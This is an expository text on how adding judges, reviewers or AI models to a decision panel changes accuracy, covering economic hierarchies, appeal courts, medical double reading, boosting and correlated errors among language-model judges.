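Economists have studied the same two rules as ways to organise a company or a whole economy. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; final version 1986) compares two systems for choosing projects. In a hierarchy, a lower office passes the projects it likes to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms work separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so it needs only one approval. With equally skilled evaluators, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones.

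To choose between a polyarchy and a hierarchy, Sah and Stiglitz imagine that two evaluators review every project. Both systems accept a project that both evaluators like and reject one that both dislike, so the choice depends only on projects with mixed reviews. If those projects make money on average, the system should accept them, as a polyarchy does. If they lose money on average, it should reject them, as a hierarchy does.

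Let r be the share of projects that are good, s the chance that an evaluator approves a good one, and f the chance that an evaluator approves a bad one. If a good project earns G and a bad one loses L, a polyarchy is better when

r × G × s(1 − s) > (1 − r) × L × f(1 − f)

This is the general form of the test from the medical example. With r = 0.05, s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it requires G/L to exceed 10.7. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, it reduces to 1 − s > f. A polyarchy is then better if an evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to approve a bad one.

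A higher share of good projects favours the polyarchy. For the two medical judges, the hospital should accept a positive verdict from either one when the ratio of harms is above 10.7. This threshold falls to 2.25 if 20 percent of patients are ill and rises to about 56 if only 1 percent are. A specialist clinic and a national screening programme could therefore need different rules even if their doctors are equally good and they agree about how bad each error is.

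The rules also create different amounts of work for the second judge, who needs to see only the 135 patients the first judge said yes to if both must say yes, but the other 865 if either may say yes. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes the cost of evaluations in working out how large each kind of organisation should be.

This assumes that the judges behave the same way under either rule. Sah and Stiglitz also consider evaluators who choose how strict to be. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its approvals and that some of the projects it sees have already been rejected elsewhere. An office in a hierarchy knows that the other office also has to approve. In their model, firms in a polyarchy therefore set higher standards than offices in a hierarchy.

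When evaluators' standards are fixed, a poor pool of projects favours the hierarchy. Letting each system adjust its standards can reverse that result. In an example with equal gains and losses and uniformly distributed errors in valuing projects, the polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy when fewer than half the projects are good. Both systems become stricter when the pool is poor, so their evaluators reject more of the good projects. The polyarchy gives those projects a second chance.

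Radiologists also seem to adjust how strict they are to the situation. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), half of them from women with cancer. When the same images were read in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, double reading with a consensus discussion had correctly identified 61 percent of the cancers and 98 percent of the healthy cases. In the study, the figures were 81 and 67 percent. With help from an AI system designed to match normal screening performance, they were 75 and 86 percent. The radiologists found 16 cancers with the AI that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. A hospital considering a new rule should therefore measure its judges while they work under that rule.

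### A second opinion that can lead to a third

When both answers are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, a second judge who is only as good as the first can still be useful if a third judge settles their disagreements.

Levmore's *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions* applies this to courts of appeal, where three judges usually review a lower court's ruling together. He proposes that one judge review it alone first. If that judge agrees with the lower court, the ruling stands. If not, a second appellate judge joins, and the case is decided by majority vote among the two appellate judges and the original judge.

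Suppose each of the three is right two-thirds of the time, independently of the others. The first two are both right in 4/9 of cases and both wrong in 1/9. They disagree in the other 4/9, and the third judge settles two-thirds of those correctly. The final ruling is therefore right with probability

4/9 + (4/9 × 2/3) = 20/27

or about 74 percent, up from 67 percent. The appeal court uses an average of 1.44 judges per case, compared with three for a full panel.

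Levmore points out that the tie-breaking judge is no more likely to be correct than the first judge was. The procedure still helps because once an equally good judge disagrees with the first verdict, that verdict has only a 50% chance of being right, while an independent third judge is still right two-thirds of the time.

For any two judges of equal accuracy, whether or not their errors are related, the gain from a third is

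share of disputed cases × (third judge's accuracy on disputed cases − 1/2)

If each judge in Levmore's procedure is right two-thirds of the time, calling a third judge when the first two disagree raises accuracy by 4/9 × 1/6, or 2/27. The gain depends on how often the third judge is right about *disputed* cases, which may be much lower than the same judge's overall accuracy. Suppose half of all appeals are easy and judges decide 95 percent of them correctly, while the other half are hard and judges decide only 38 percent of them correctly. Each judge is then right 66.5 percent of the time overall, or almost two-thirds. But most disputes are about hard cases, so the third judge is right in only 47.6 percent of disputes, and calling a third judge lowers accuracy to 65.8 percent.

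The gain also disappears if the third judge always follows the second, because the final ruling is then always the second judge's, which is right two-thirds of the time. A judge who joins because a colleague wants to reverse already knows both earlier opinions, and the experiment in which pathologists reread skin biopsies shows how strongly an earlier verdict can influence an expert. A court could reduce this influence by asking the third judge to vote before revealing which of the others wanted to reverse, although the judge would still see the lower court's reasoning.

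### The case for a full panel

If all the judges are equally good and independent, a full panel of three appellate judges who ignore the lower court's ruling is also right in 20 of 27 cases. Levmore's procedure is as accurate with about half the work, but it makes a different mix of errors because it reverses a ruling only if two appellate judges in a row want to. It corrects 44 percent of the lower court's wrong rulings and overturns 11 percent of the right ones, compared with 74 percent and 26 percent for the full panel. Anyone who thinks it much worse to leave a wrong ruling in place, such as a wrongful conviction, than to overturn a right one has a reason to prefer the panel.

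The comparison also depends on how accurate the lower court is. Suppose each appellate judge is right 70 percent of the time, so that a panel of three is right 78.4 percent of the time. If the lower court is also right 70 percent of the time, Levmore's procedure matches the panel. If the lower court is right in only 60 percent of the cases that reach the appeal court, his procedure is right in 74.2 percent, and if the lower court is right in 50 percent, his procedure is right in 70 percent. Lower-court accuracy of 50 or 60 percent in these cases is plausible if people tend to appeal when they have good reason to think the court was wrong. But a trial judge who has heard the witnesses may judge the facts better than anyone reading the transcript. If the lower court is right 80 percent of the time, Levmore's procedure is right 82.6 percent of the time. A full panel that gave the lower court's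 ruling its proper weight would be right 84.7 percent of the time, so the only remaining advantage of his procedure would be its lower cost.

Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argue more generally that adding judges should improve a court's performance if each judge is reasonably good. They also warn that the coherence of a body of law doesn't depend on individual judges in the same simple way. A court can answer more separate questions correctly without its rulings fitting together any better, and calculations based on votes don't measure how well the rulings fit.

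A legal system can also require agreement over time instead of adding judges to one case. Vermeule (2011) proposes that the US Supreme Court should need two successive decisions to create binding law. A mistaken decision would become law only if a later one repeated it, but sound decisions would also take longer to become law. As with two doctors, the second decision protects against mistakes only if it doesn't merely copy the first.

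### When two newcomers should outvote the first judge

With a third judge, two weaker judges can overrule a stronger one. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan consider adding two judges to a group that decides by majority, where all the judges are independent and better than chance. The addition improves the group's decisions if the new judges' log-odds weights add up to more than the weight of any existing member. When the group starts with a single judge, adding two helps only if this condition holds.

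The two new judges change the first judge's decision only when they both disagree with it. If their accuracies are a and b and the first judge's is p, they overrule it correctly in a fraction ab(1 − p) of cases and wrongly in a fraction (1 − a)(1 − b)p. Correct overrulings are more common than wrong ones exactly when the new judges' weights add up to more than the first judge's.

Shapley and Grofman's group of judges with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 fails the test. The two weaker judges correctly overrule the best one in 9.9 percent of cases and wrongly in 12.6 percent, so the best judge should decide alone.

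When a first judge with accuracy 0.8 and a second with accuracy 0.7 disagree, the first is right 63.2 percent of the time, so a third judge who settles their disagreements has to be right more often than that to improve the decision. If the third judge's accuracy is 0.7, the final decision is right 82.6 percent of the time. If it is 0.6, the hospital would do better to keep the first verdict.

When the first two judges are equally good, a much weaker third judge can still help by settling their disagreements. Two judges with an accuracy of 0.9 disagree 18 percent of the time, and a coin toss would settle half of those cases correctly. A third judge with an accuracy of 0.6 settles 60 percent of them correctly, which raises overall accuracy from 90 to 91.8 percent. Shapley and Grofman give an example with three judges of that accuracy. If their majority vote decides only the cases where the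 two best judges disagree, the group is right 92.7 percent of the time. If all five vote as equals, the group is right 87.7 percent of the time, which is worse than one of the best judges alone.

### Second and third readings of breast biopsies

The breast biopsy simulation by Elmore and colleagues used a third reader in the way Levmore proposes, although the first reader was another pathologist rather than a lower court. Each of the 115 pathologists read one of four sets of 60 slides. The researchers formed every ordered group of three pathologists who had read the same slide, more than five million in total. If all three gave different diagnoses, the simulation used the one of middle severity.

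When every slide had a second reading, wrong diagnoses fell from 24.7 to 18.1 percent of the total. Diagnoses that were too severe fell from 9.9 to 6.0 percent, and those that were too mild from 14.8 to 12.1 percent. A tie-breaker should reduce both kinds of error, unlike a rule that always accepts the more severe of two diagnoses. The first two readers disagreed about 29.6 percent of slides, so each slide needed about 2.3 readers on average. Only 3.7 percent of the slides with invasive cancer needed a third reader, compared with 55.9 percent of those with atypia, and more than a third of the final diagnoses for the atypia slides were still wrong.

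The benefit depended a good deal on which slides got a second reading. Many American laboratories require one for every new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In the simulation, this policy sent 10.4 percent of readings to a second pathologist and reduced the error rate only to 23.9 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The policy had little effect because single readers rarely misclassified invasive cancer. Getting a second opinion when the first pathologist wanted one, or when the laboratory's policy required one, reduced the rate to 19.2 percent, which achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from reading every slide twice.

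Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week also made fewer errors on their own, misclassifying 21.5 percent of slides compared with 26.4 percent for the others. Panels made up entirely of these busier pathologists had an error rate of 14.3 percent, the lowest of any policy. The drop from 21.5 to 14.3 percent is a fairer measure of what the extra readings added, since comparing the panels with all pathologists reading alone would also count the benefit of choosing more experienced people.

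These results come from independent readings of single slides. In a hospital, the second pathologist often knows the first diagnosis and can look at more of the tissue. Knowing the diagnosis could make the two pathologists' errors more alike, while seeing more tissue could prevent some errors, so the simulation doesn't show how much a real hospital would gain. It also didn't measure whether patients lived longer or avoided unnecessary treatment.

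### Reading mammograms with AI

European screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram and ask someone else to settle their disagreements. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports results for this procedure from 257,671 mammograms taken in southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. The first reader alone recognised 63.7 percent of cancers and 97.8 percent of healthy cases, while double reading with arbitration recognised 73.9 percent and 97.9 percent. The full procedure found many more cancers without raising more false alarms, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the second reader and how much from the arbitrator.

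The largest recent trial of AI in mammography screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. They excluded 19 women from the analysis, which left 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

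The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI support wouldn't raise the rate by more than 20 percent, a ratio of 1.20, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but it did not show that it was better.

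Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent with standard double reading, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also cites an earlier analysis of the same women. In that analysis, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings with AI.

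Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from these additional cancers, not from the smaller number of interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78 percent. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the patient. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this overdiagnosis.

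The trial tested a whole workflow, not just the addition of another judge. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate risk, and two read those with a high risk. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. Many women therefore had fewer human readers than under the standard procedure, and the decision support could influence the radiologists' verdicts. We can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from having two people read the high-risk mammograms, how much came from the decision support, or how much an independent second verdict from the AI would have added.

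The same article describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that comes closer to testing an added judge. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was above a fixed level, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. People, not the AI, then decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers found that this procedure was better than conventional reading.

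## Adding more judges

A third judge can improve a forced choice by settling the disagreements of the first two. In larger panels, weak members likewise raise accuracy when they decide cases the strong members leave tied, but they lower it when they can outvote strong members who agree.

### Weak judges as tie-breakers

Both effects appear in the example from Shapley and Grofman described earlier, with two independent judges who have an accuracy of 0.9 and three who have 0.6:

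| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five vote as equals | 87.7% |
| One of the best judges decides alone | 90.0% |
| The two best decide, and the other three break ties | 92.7% |

The equal vote does badly because three weak judges can overrule two strong ones. They do so wrongly in 5.2 percent of cases (0.81 × 0.4³) and rightly in only 0.2 percent (0.01 × 0.6³). These overrulings account for the whole difference between the first rule and the third.

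Log-odds weights have the same effect without a special rule for ties. Each strong judge has a weight of 2.20 and each weak one 0.41. When the strong judges agree, their combined weight is 4.39, against at most 1.22 for the weak judges. When they disagree, their votes cancel out and the weak judges decide. Overruling two strong judges who agree would take eleven unanimous judges with an accuracy of 0.6.

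The weights don't have to be exact, so rough estimates of the judges' accuracy are often good enough. Shapley and Grofman point out that weights of 0.26 for each strong judge and 0.16 for each weak one lead to the same decisions as weights of 0.47 and 0.02, because the same groups of judges win under both.

They also suggest splitting the panel into blocs when some members tend to make the same mistakes, so that errors are related within each bloc but not between blocs. Each bloc reaches a verdict by whatever rule works best inside it, and that verdict counts as one judge's vote, with a weight based on the bloc's accuracy. They expect this to work well even if errors are slightly correlated between blocs.

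### Boosting

If the judges are computer programs that learn from examples, a designer can train them to make different mistakes. Boosting trains later programs on the errors of earlier ones, then combines their decisions. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), Robert Schapire proved that this can produce a highly accurate predictor from many programs that are each only slightly better than chance.

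Schapire's construction starts with three learners. The first trains on ordinary examples. The second trains on a selection of examples that the first gets right exactly half the time, so it gains nothing by copying the first. The third trains only on examples where the first two disagree, and it breaks their ties. If each learner's error rate on its own kind of examples is at most e, the trio's error rate is at most

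3e² − 2e³

This is also the error rate of three independent judges. With e = 0.4, it is 0.352. Repeating the construction with trios in place of single learners lowers the bound to 0.284 with nine learners, 0.197 with 27 and 0.101 with 81.

AdaBoost, a later version by Schapire and Yoav Freund, adds learners one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that the latest learner got wrong. In the final vote, each learner's weight is proportional to the log-odds of its accuracy on the training examples, measured with the example weights used to train it.

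Boosting requires examples with known answers and learners that can still beat chance on cases that were difficult for earlier learners. Someone who builds a panel from existing language models can choose which models to include, but usually can't train one to be right where another is wrong.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose a panel has k equally accurate judges, and every pair has the same error correlation φ. The share of judges who are right varies from case to case. If the judges' errors were independent, the variance of that share would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is each judge's accuracy. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (k − 1)φ. The variance is therefore the same as for a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

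effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As the number of judges k grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it. At φ = 0.39, a panel of any size has at most 2.56 effective votes.

The effective number of votes doesn't translate directly into accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) predicts accuracy with a formula that assumes each case has its own probability q of being judged correctly. It also assumes that q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean p and a spread that depends on the correlation. In tests on panels of repeated votes by a single language model, the formula's predictions were always within 0.02 of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 0.08 or 0.09.

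For judges with an accuracy of 0.8 and a φ of 0.39, the two formulas give:

| Judges | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 1.95 | 83.5% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 2.18 | 84.2% | 98.0% |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 85.3% | 100% |

The first two extra judges add 2.6 percentage points, and all later ones together add only 2.7.

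A high effective number of votes doesn't make a panel good. Nine people who answer by tossing coins have nine effective votes, but their majority does no better than chance. The number also depends on what the panel is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 language models had only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes when judged on right and wrong answers. The same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.75 people, depending on the task, when the measure was how many people it would take to estimate the spread of human opinion equally well.

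### Nine language models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from a dataset called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

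The nine models had 2.18 effective votes, and the error correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In a simulation that kept each model's error pattern but made the errors independent, the panel was right about 94 percent of the time.

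All nine models were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, nine models with the same accuracy would all have been right on about 29 pairs and all wrong on fewer than one. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right 90.9 percent of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right 63.1 percent of the time.

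The panel still scored 4.5 points higher than the average of its nine models, which was 67.5 percent. Someone without labelled examples could not have identified the best model in advance, and picking one at random would have given a lower score on average than using the whole panel.

Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 items from each of three other datasets, and the panel did worse than its best member on all three. The gap was 6.5 points on SNLI, which uses the same task. It was 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, where the models chose the more plausible of two explanations, and 2.8 points on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two responses. The effective number of votes stayed between 1.99 and 2.48.

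Choosing models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Using only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. For six of the nine models, dropping that model alone made the majority vote more accurate, by up to 1.3 points. Weighting votes by model accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

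Some of these shared errors may not be real errors. Of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, where the most common human answer is a debatable standard. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people gave the same answer.

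Kohli's models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared the errors of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1 percent when they judged research reports and 20.6 percent when they judged the work of coding agents. By comparison, two judges who are each wrong 8 percent of the time and have a φ of 0.39 would both be wrong on about 28 percent of the cases that either gets wrong. The newer models' errors may therefore overlap less than those of Kohli's models, at least on these tasks.

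### Comparing panels with their best members

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a panel that did beat every member. Its judges checked whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The researchers created 21 judges by giving seven models three differently worded prompts each. The majority was right on 95.2 percent of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1 percent for the best judge. Yet the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, about the same as in Kohli's study, so the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

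The reference answers favoured the panel. Each product came with a label from the program that had generated its description. When the panel's majority agreed with this label, as it did for 88.9 percent of products, the researchers accepted the label as correct without checking it. An expert decided the rest. If the panel's majority and the original label were both wrong, a judge who gave the right answer was therefore marked wrong.

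The researchers' own audit helps show how much this matters. An expert rechecked 400 of the accepted labels and rejected 12, and the researchers used this to estimate that about 2.1 percent of all the final labels were wrong. The panel's lead of 3.1 points would disappear only if the best judge had been right on at least about half of the products with wrong labels. That isn't very likely, given how often the judges made the same mistakes, so the panel probably was better than its best member, though perhaps by less than 3.1 points.

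Different models helped more than different prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9 percent of the time. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges that used models from the same family and 0.34 between judges that used models from different families.

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found almost no gain from combining three judges. They tested 16 small language models on deciding whether a student's answer matched a known correct one, then formed every possible trio from the best five. The best trio was right 89.61 percent of the time, just 0.06 points more than the best single model, and needed three times as many model calls. The standard error was about 0.12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The worst trio scored 88.82 percent, less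 than the best model alone.

| Panel | Majority vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI (9 judges) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI (9) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI (9) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench (9) | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Scarinci and colleagues (21) | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best trio (3) | 89.61% | 89.55% |

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that a panel of three language models never beat the most accurate individual judge on the same material, and trailed it by as much as 12.8 points. That comparison favoured the individual judge, because the researchers picked it using the same cases. In 73 of the 84 cases where a separate decision model was confident but wrong, the panel's combined verdict was the same wrong answer.

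Still, the most accurate individual members don't necessarily make the best panel. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues compared picking the most accurate members with every other possible selection from their 32 models. There was always a panel that was both more accurate and more varied in its errors. Swapping at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and one measure of the panel's effective size by 25 to 56 percent.

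### When more votes make an answer worse

A majority vote improves the answer to a case only if each judge is more likely than not to get that case right. An average accuracy above one half across all cases isn't enough. In an earlier example, judges were right 99 percent of the time on easy cases and 49 percent of the time on equally common difficult ones, so each was right 74 percent of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of case, a majority vote of 101 such judges is right about 71 percent of the time. As the panel grows further, it gets more of the difficult cases wrong, and its overall accuracy falls towards 50 percent.

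Peng and colleagues found the same effect when a single model voted repeatedly. They asked language models whether a report, or a log of a coding agent's work, met a specific written requirement. A model's answer can vary between attempts, so they had each model judge every item nine times and took the majority answer.

For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they divided the coding items into those it got right in more than half of the nine attempts and those it got right less often. On the second group, which made up 19.8 percent of the items, its accuracy changed as follows:

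| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on weak items | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The final zero follows from how the researchers formed the groups. If the model gets an item right in fewer than five of nine attempts, the majority of those nine votes must be wrong, though a majority of nine fresh attempts would get some of these items right. But the general effect doesn't depend on the grouping. If a model has a 40 percent chance of judging an item correctly, a majority of three independent attempts is right 35 percent of the time and a majority of nine only 27 percent.

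On the coding items, five of the six models tested had a higher overall score with nine votes than with one, by 0.6 to 4.0 points, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. Compared with one vote, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes but 3.6 points lower with nine. The overall score gives equal weight to requirements that the agent met and those it didn't. Repeated voting removes random variation in a model's answers, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes almost every time.

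In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the small model Qwen3-1.7B made nearly the same errors each time it attempted one set of questions; the correlation between its errors on different attempts was at least 0.94. Its accuracy rose from 46.3 percent with one vote to 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

### Letting a minority reject

A simple majority is also a poor rule when most of the judges approve almost everything. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges rejected less than 4 percent of the valid feedback (their false exclusion rate, α), but also less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback (their error catch rate, β).

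The researchers used a panel of 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human judgments for six models. With a majority vote, the largest error was 14.8 percentage points. With a minority veto, which counted feedback as invalid if at least four judges rejected it, the largest error was 2.8 points.

Much of this difference came from missing data. The judges gave no usable verdict in 9.7 percent of cases, and the majority vote was very sensitive to these gaps. After the researchers repaired most of them, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points, which is the fairer figure to compare with 2.8. The gaps hardly affected the veto, which is a practical advantage. But the researchers chose the threshold of four using human labels, so it may not be the best threshold for another panel or task.

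The log-odds rule explains why a few objections can outweigh many approvals. Suppose each judge has an α of 0.04 and a β of 0.25. An objection multiplies the odds that the feedback is invalid by 0.25/0.04, or 6.25, while an approval divides them by only 0.96/0.75, or 1.28. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. At that base rate, if the judges' errors are independent, three objections against eleven approvals make the feedback more likely invalid than valid. Shared errors raise the number of objections needed, so a threshold of four is plausible.

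The veto estimated the share of valid feedback well, though it was not very accurate on individual items. It wrongly rejected 4.5 percent of the valid feedback and caught only 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, while the majority vote caught 19.2 percent. For 1,000 items, 925 of them valid, these rates give about 42 wrong rejections and 52 wrong approvals. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the panel approves 93.5 percent of the items when 92.5 percent are valid.

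Someone who needs a correct verdict on each item would do better to approve everything, which is right 92.5 percent of the time, than to use the veto, which is right 90.7 percent of the time. The ratio β/α is 6.9, below the override threshold of 12.3 for feedback that is 92.5 percent valid. The veto clears the chance threshold, so it can still help someone who is free to discard feedback. Of the items it approves, 94.5 percent are valid, compared with 92.5 percent of all items.

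### What weak judges add

Weak judges can be useful even when they never change a decision. When the two strong judges in Shapley and Grofman's example agree, they are wrong in about 1.2 percent of cases, and the three weak judges can't outvote them. But if all three weak judges support the verdict, the chance that it is wrong falls to 0.4 percent, and if all three oppose it, the chance rises to 4 percent. A hospital that can recheck only a few cases should start with the ones where all three weak judges oppose the verdict.

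The language-model panels show the same pattern. In Kohli's study, verdicts with even one dissenting vote were much less reliable than unanimous ones. In the study of product descriptions, the winning answer was right in 98.8 percent of cases when more than 85 percent of the judges chose it, but in only 65.1 percent when fewer than half did. The reference answers exaggerate this difference, but the expert who audited the verdicts also found one, rejecting none of 100 unanimous verdicts and 12 of 300 others.

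Li makes a general argument for keeping weak judges. If someone knows exactly how reliable each judge is, an extra vote can never make the best possible probability estimate worse, because a useless vote can get zero weight. In practice, one has to estimate each judge's reliability from labelled cases. Li did this for panels of 38 to 174 automated judges, then adjusted the combined probabilities to match how often the panel was right. On all four sets of questions, the adjusted probabilities were better with all the judges than with only the five most accurate.

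Before the adjustment, dropping the weak judges worked better. On one set, the three most accurate judges were right 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for the full panel of 38, even though Li had weighted the votes by each judge's estimated reliability. Li calculated the weights as if the judges' errors were independent, which gave too much influence to large groups of similar judges.

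The size of Li's gains is hard to interpret. On that same set, the adjusted panel's average log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer too low a probability, was 0.016, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98 percent. That is surprising for a panel that had been wrong on a quarter of the questions, even after its probabilities were adjusted. Other researchers should check the result before relying on its size, but the argument that dissent marks uncertain cases doesn't depend on the size of the gains.

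### Whether one more judge is worth the price

Adding one judge to an odd-numbered panel with equal votes changes no verdicts if ties leave the existing verdict in place. When three judges split two to one, for example, a fourth can at most produce a tie. To change a verdict, the panel has to add two judges, give the new judge more weight, or let the new judge replace a member.

Two extra judges can change a verdict only if the panel was split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority, so consulting them about every case is wasteful. With the judges in the earlier table (accuracy 0.8, φ 0.39), a panel of three splits two to one in about 29 percent of cases. Asking two more judges about only those cases gives the same decisions as a panel of five. For every 1,000 cases, this takes fewer than 600 extra verdicts instead of 2,000 and prevents about 9 errors.

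To test a new judge, one can take past cases with known answers and count the decisions that the judge would have corrected and those that the judge would have spoiled. The difference between the two counts is the number of errors prevented. The new judge is worth the price if

errors prevented × harm per error > verdicts bought × price per verdict

The counts of corrected and spoiled decisions need to be large enough to show whether a new judge helps. If the judge corrects 30 decisions and spoils 20, the net gain is 10, but the standard error is about √50, or 7, so the judge may have no real benefit.

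The resources needed to prevent an error vary widely between panels. Scarinci and colleagues spent 22.83 dollars running all 21 judges on 1,000 product descriptions. The full panel made 15 fewer errors per 1,000 products than a panel of nine judges using three of the models, which was right 93.7 percent of the time on average. If every judge costs the same, the 12 extra judges cost about 13 dollars, or 87 cents for each error prevented. Even if the gain is real, the best trio of the small models that Laddha and colleagues tested would prevent only 0.6 errors per 1,000 cases. It would need 2,000 extra model calls to do so, or more than 3,000 for each error prevented.

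Adding a different kind of evidence can improve a panel's decisions more than adding another similar judge. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) studied panels of language models that judged whether code was correct, and added the results of running tests on the code. When the panel was split by one vote, the test result replaced a vote on the majority side. This happened for 16.2 percent of the code samples and raised accuracy from 82.44 to 85.62 percent. In a separate measurement with a large panel, adding such a signal made no clear difference to the effective number of votes. That number is an average over all cases, so it may not show a benefit that comes only from the close ones.

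The tests alone were right 87.60 percent of the time, more often than the panel was with or without them. Using the tests alone also costs less than using the panel and testing only the close cases, unless testing a piece of code costs more than about 1.2 times as much as the panel's verdict on it.

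## Using one language model to check another

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. When a second judge rejects an answer, one can therefore ask the first model for a new one instead of leaving the case open or switching to the other answer. In this method, called rejection sampling or resampling, the first model (the solver) keeps answering the question until the second judge (the verifier) accepts an answer or the budget runs out.

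### Verifier gain

Suppose the solver is right 60 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones (α = 0.1, β = 0.5). Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 73 percent of the accepted answers are correct. The verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measure is the difference between this figure and the solver's own accuracy, here 13 percentage points. If the verifier instead accepts 85 percent of the wrong answers, as a model might when the mistakes are its own, it accepts 34 wrong answers. Only 61.4 percent of the accepted answers are then correct, and the gain is 1.4 points.

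In general,

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(β − α)/s

where s is the share of answers the verifier accepts. Unless the solver is always right or always wrong, the gain has the same sign as β − α, which is the chance threshold again.

Retrying can turn this gain into higher forced-choice accuracy. The first verifier rejects 26 of the 100 answers. If each new attempt also has a 60 percent chance of being right, fewer than 2 percent of questions have no accepted answer after three attempts, and the pair has answered 72 percent of all questions correctly. Retrying also gains a little with the lenient verifier, even though switching answers on a yes-or-no question would gain nothing because its β/α of 1.5 equals the override threshold for this solver.

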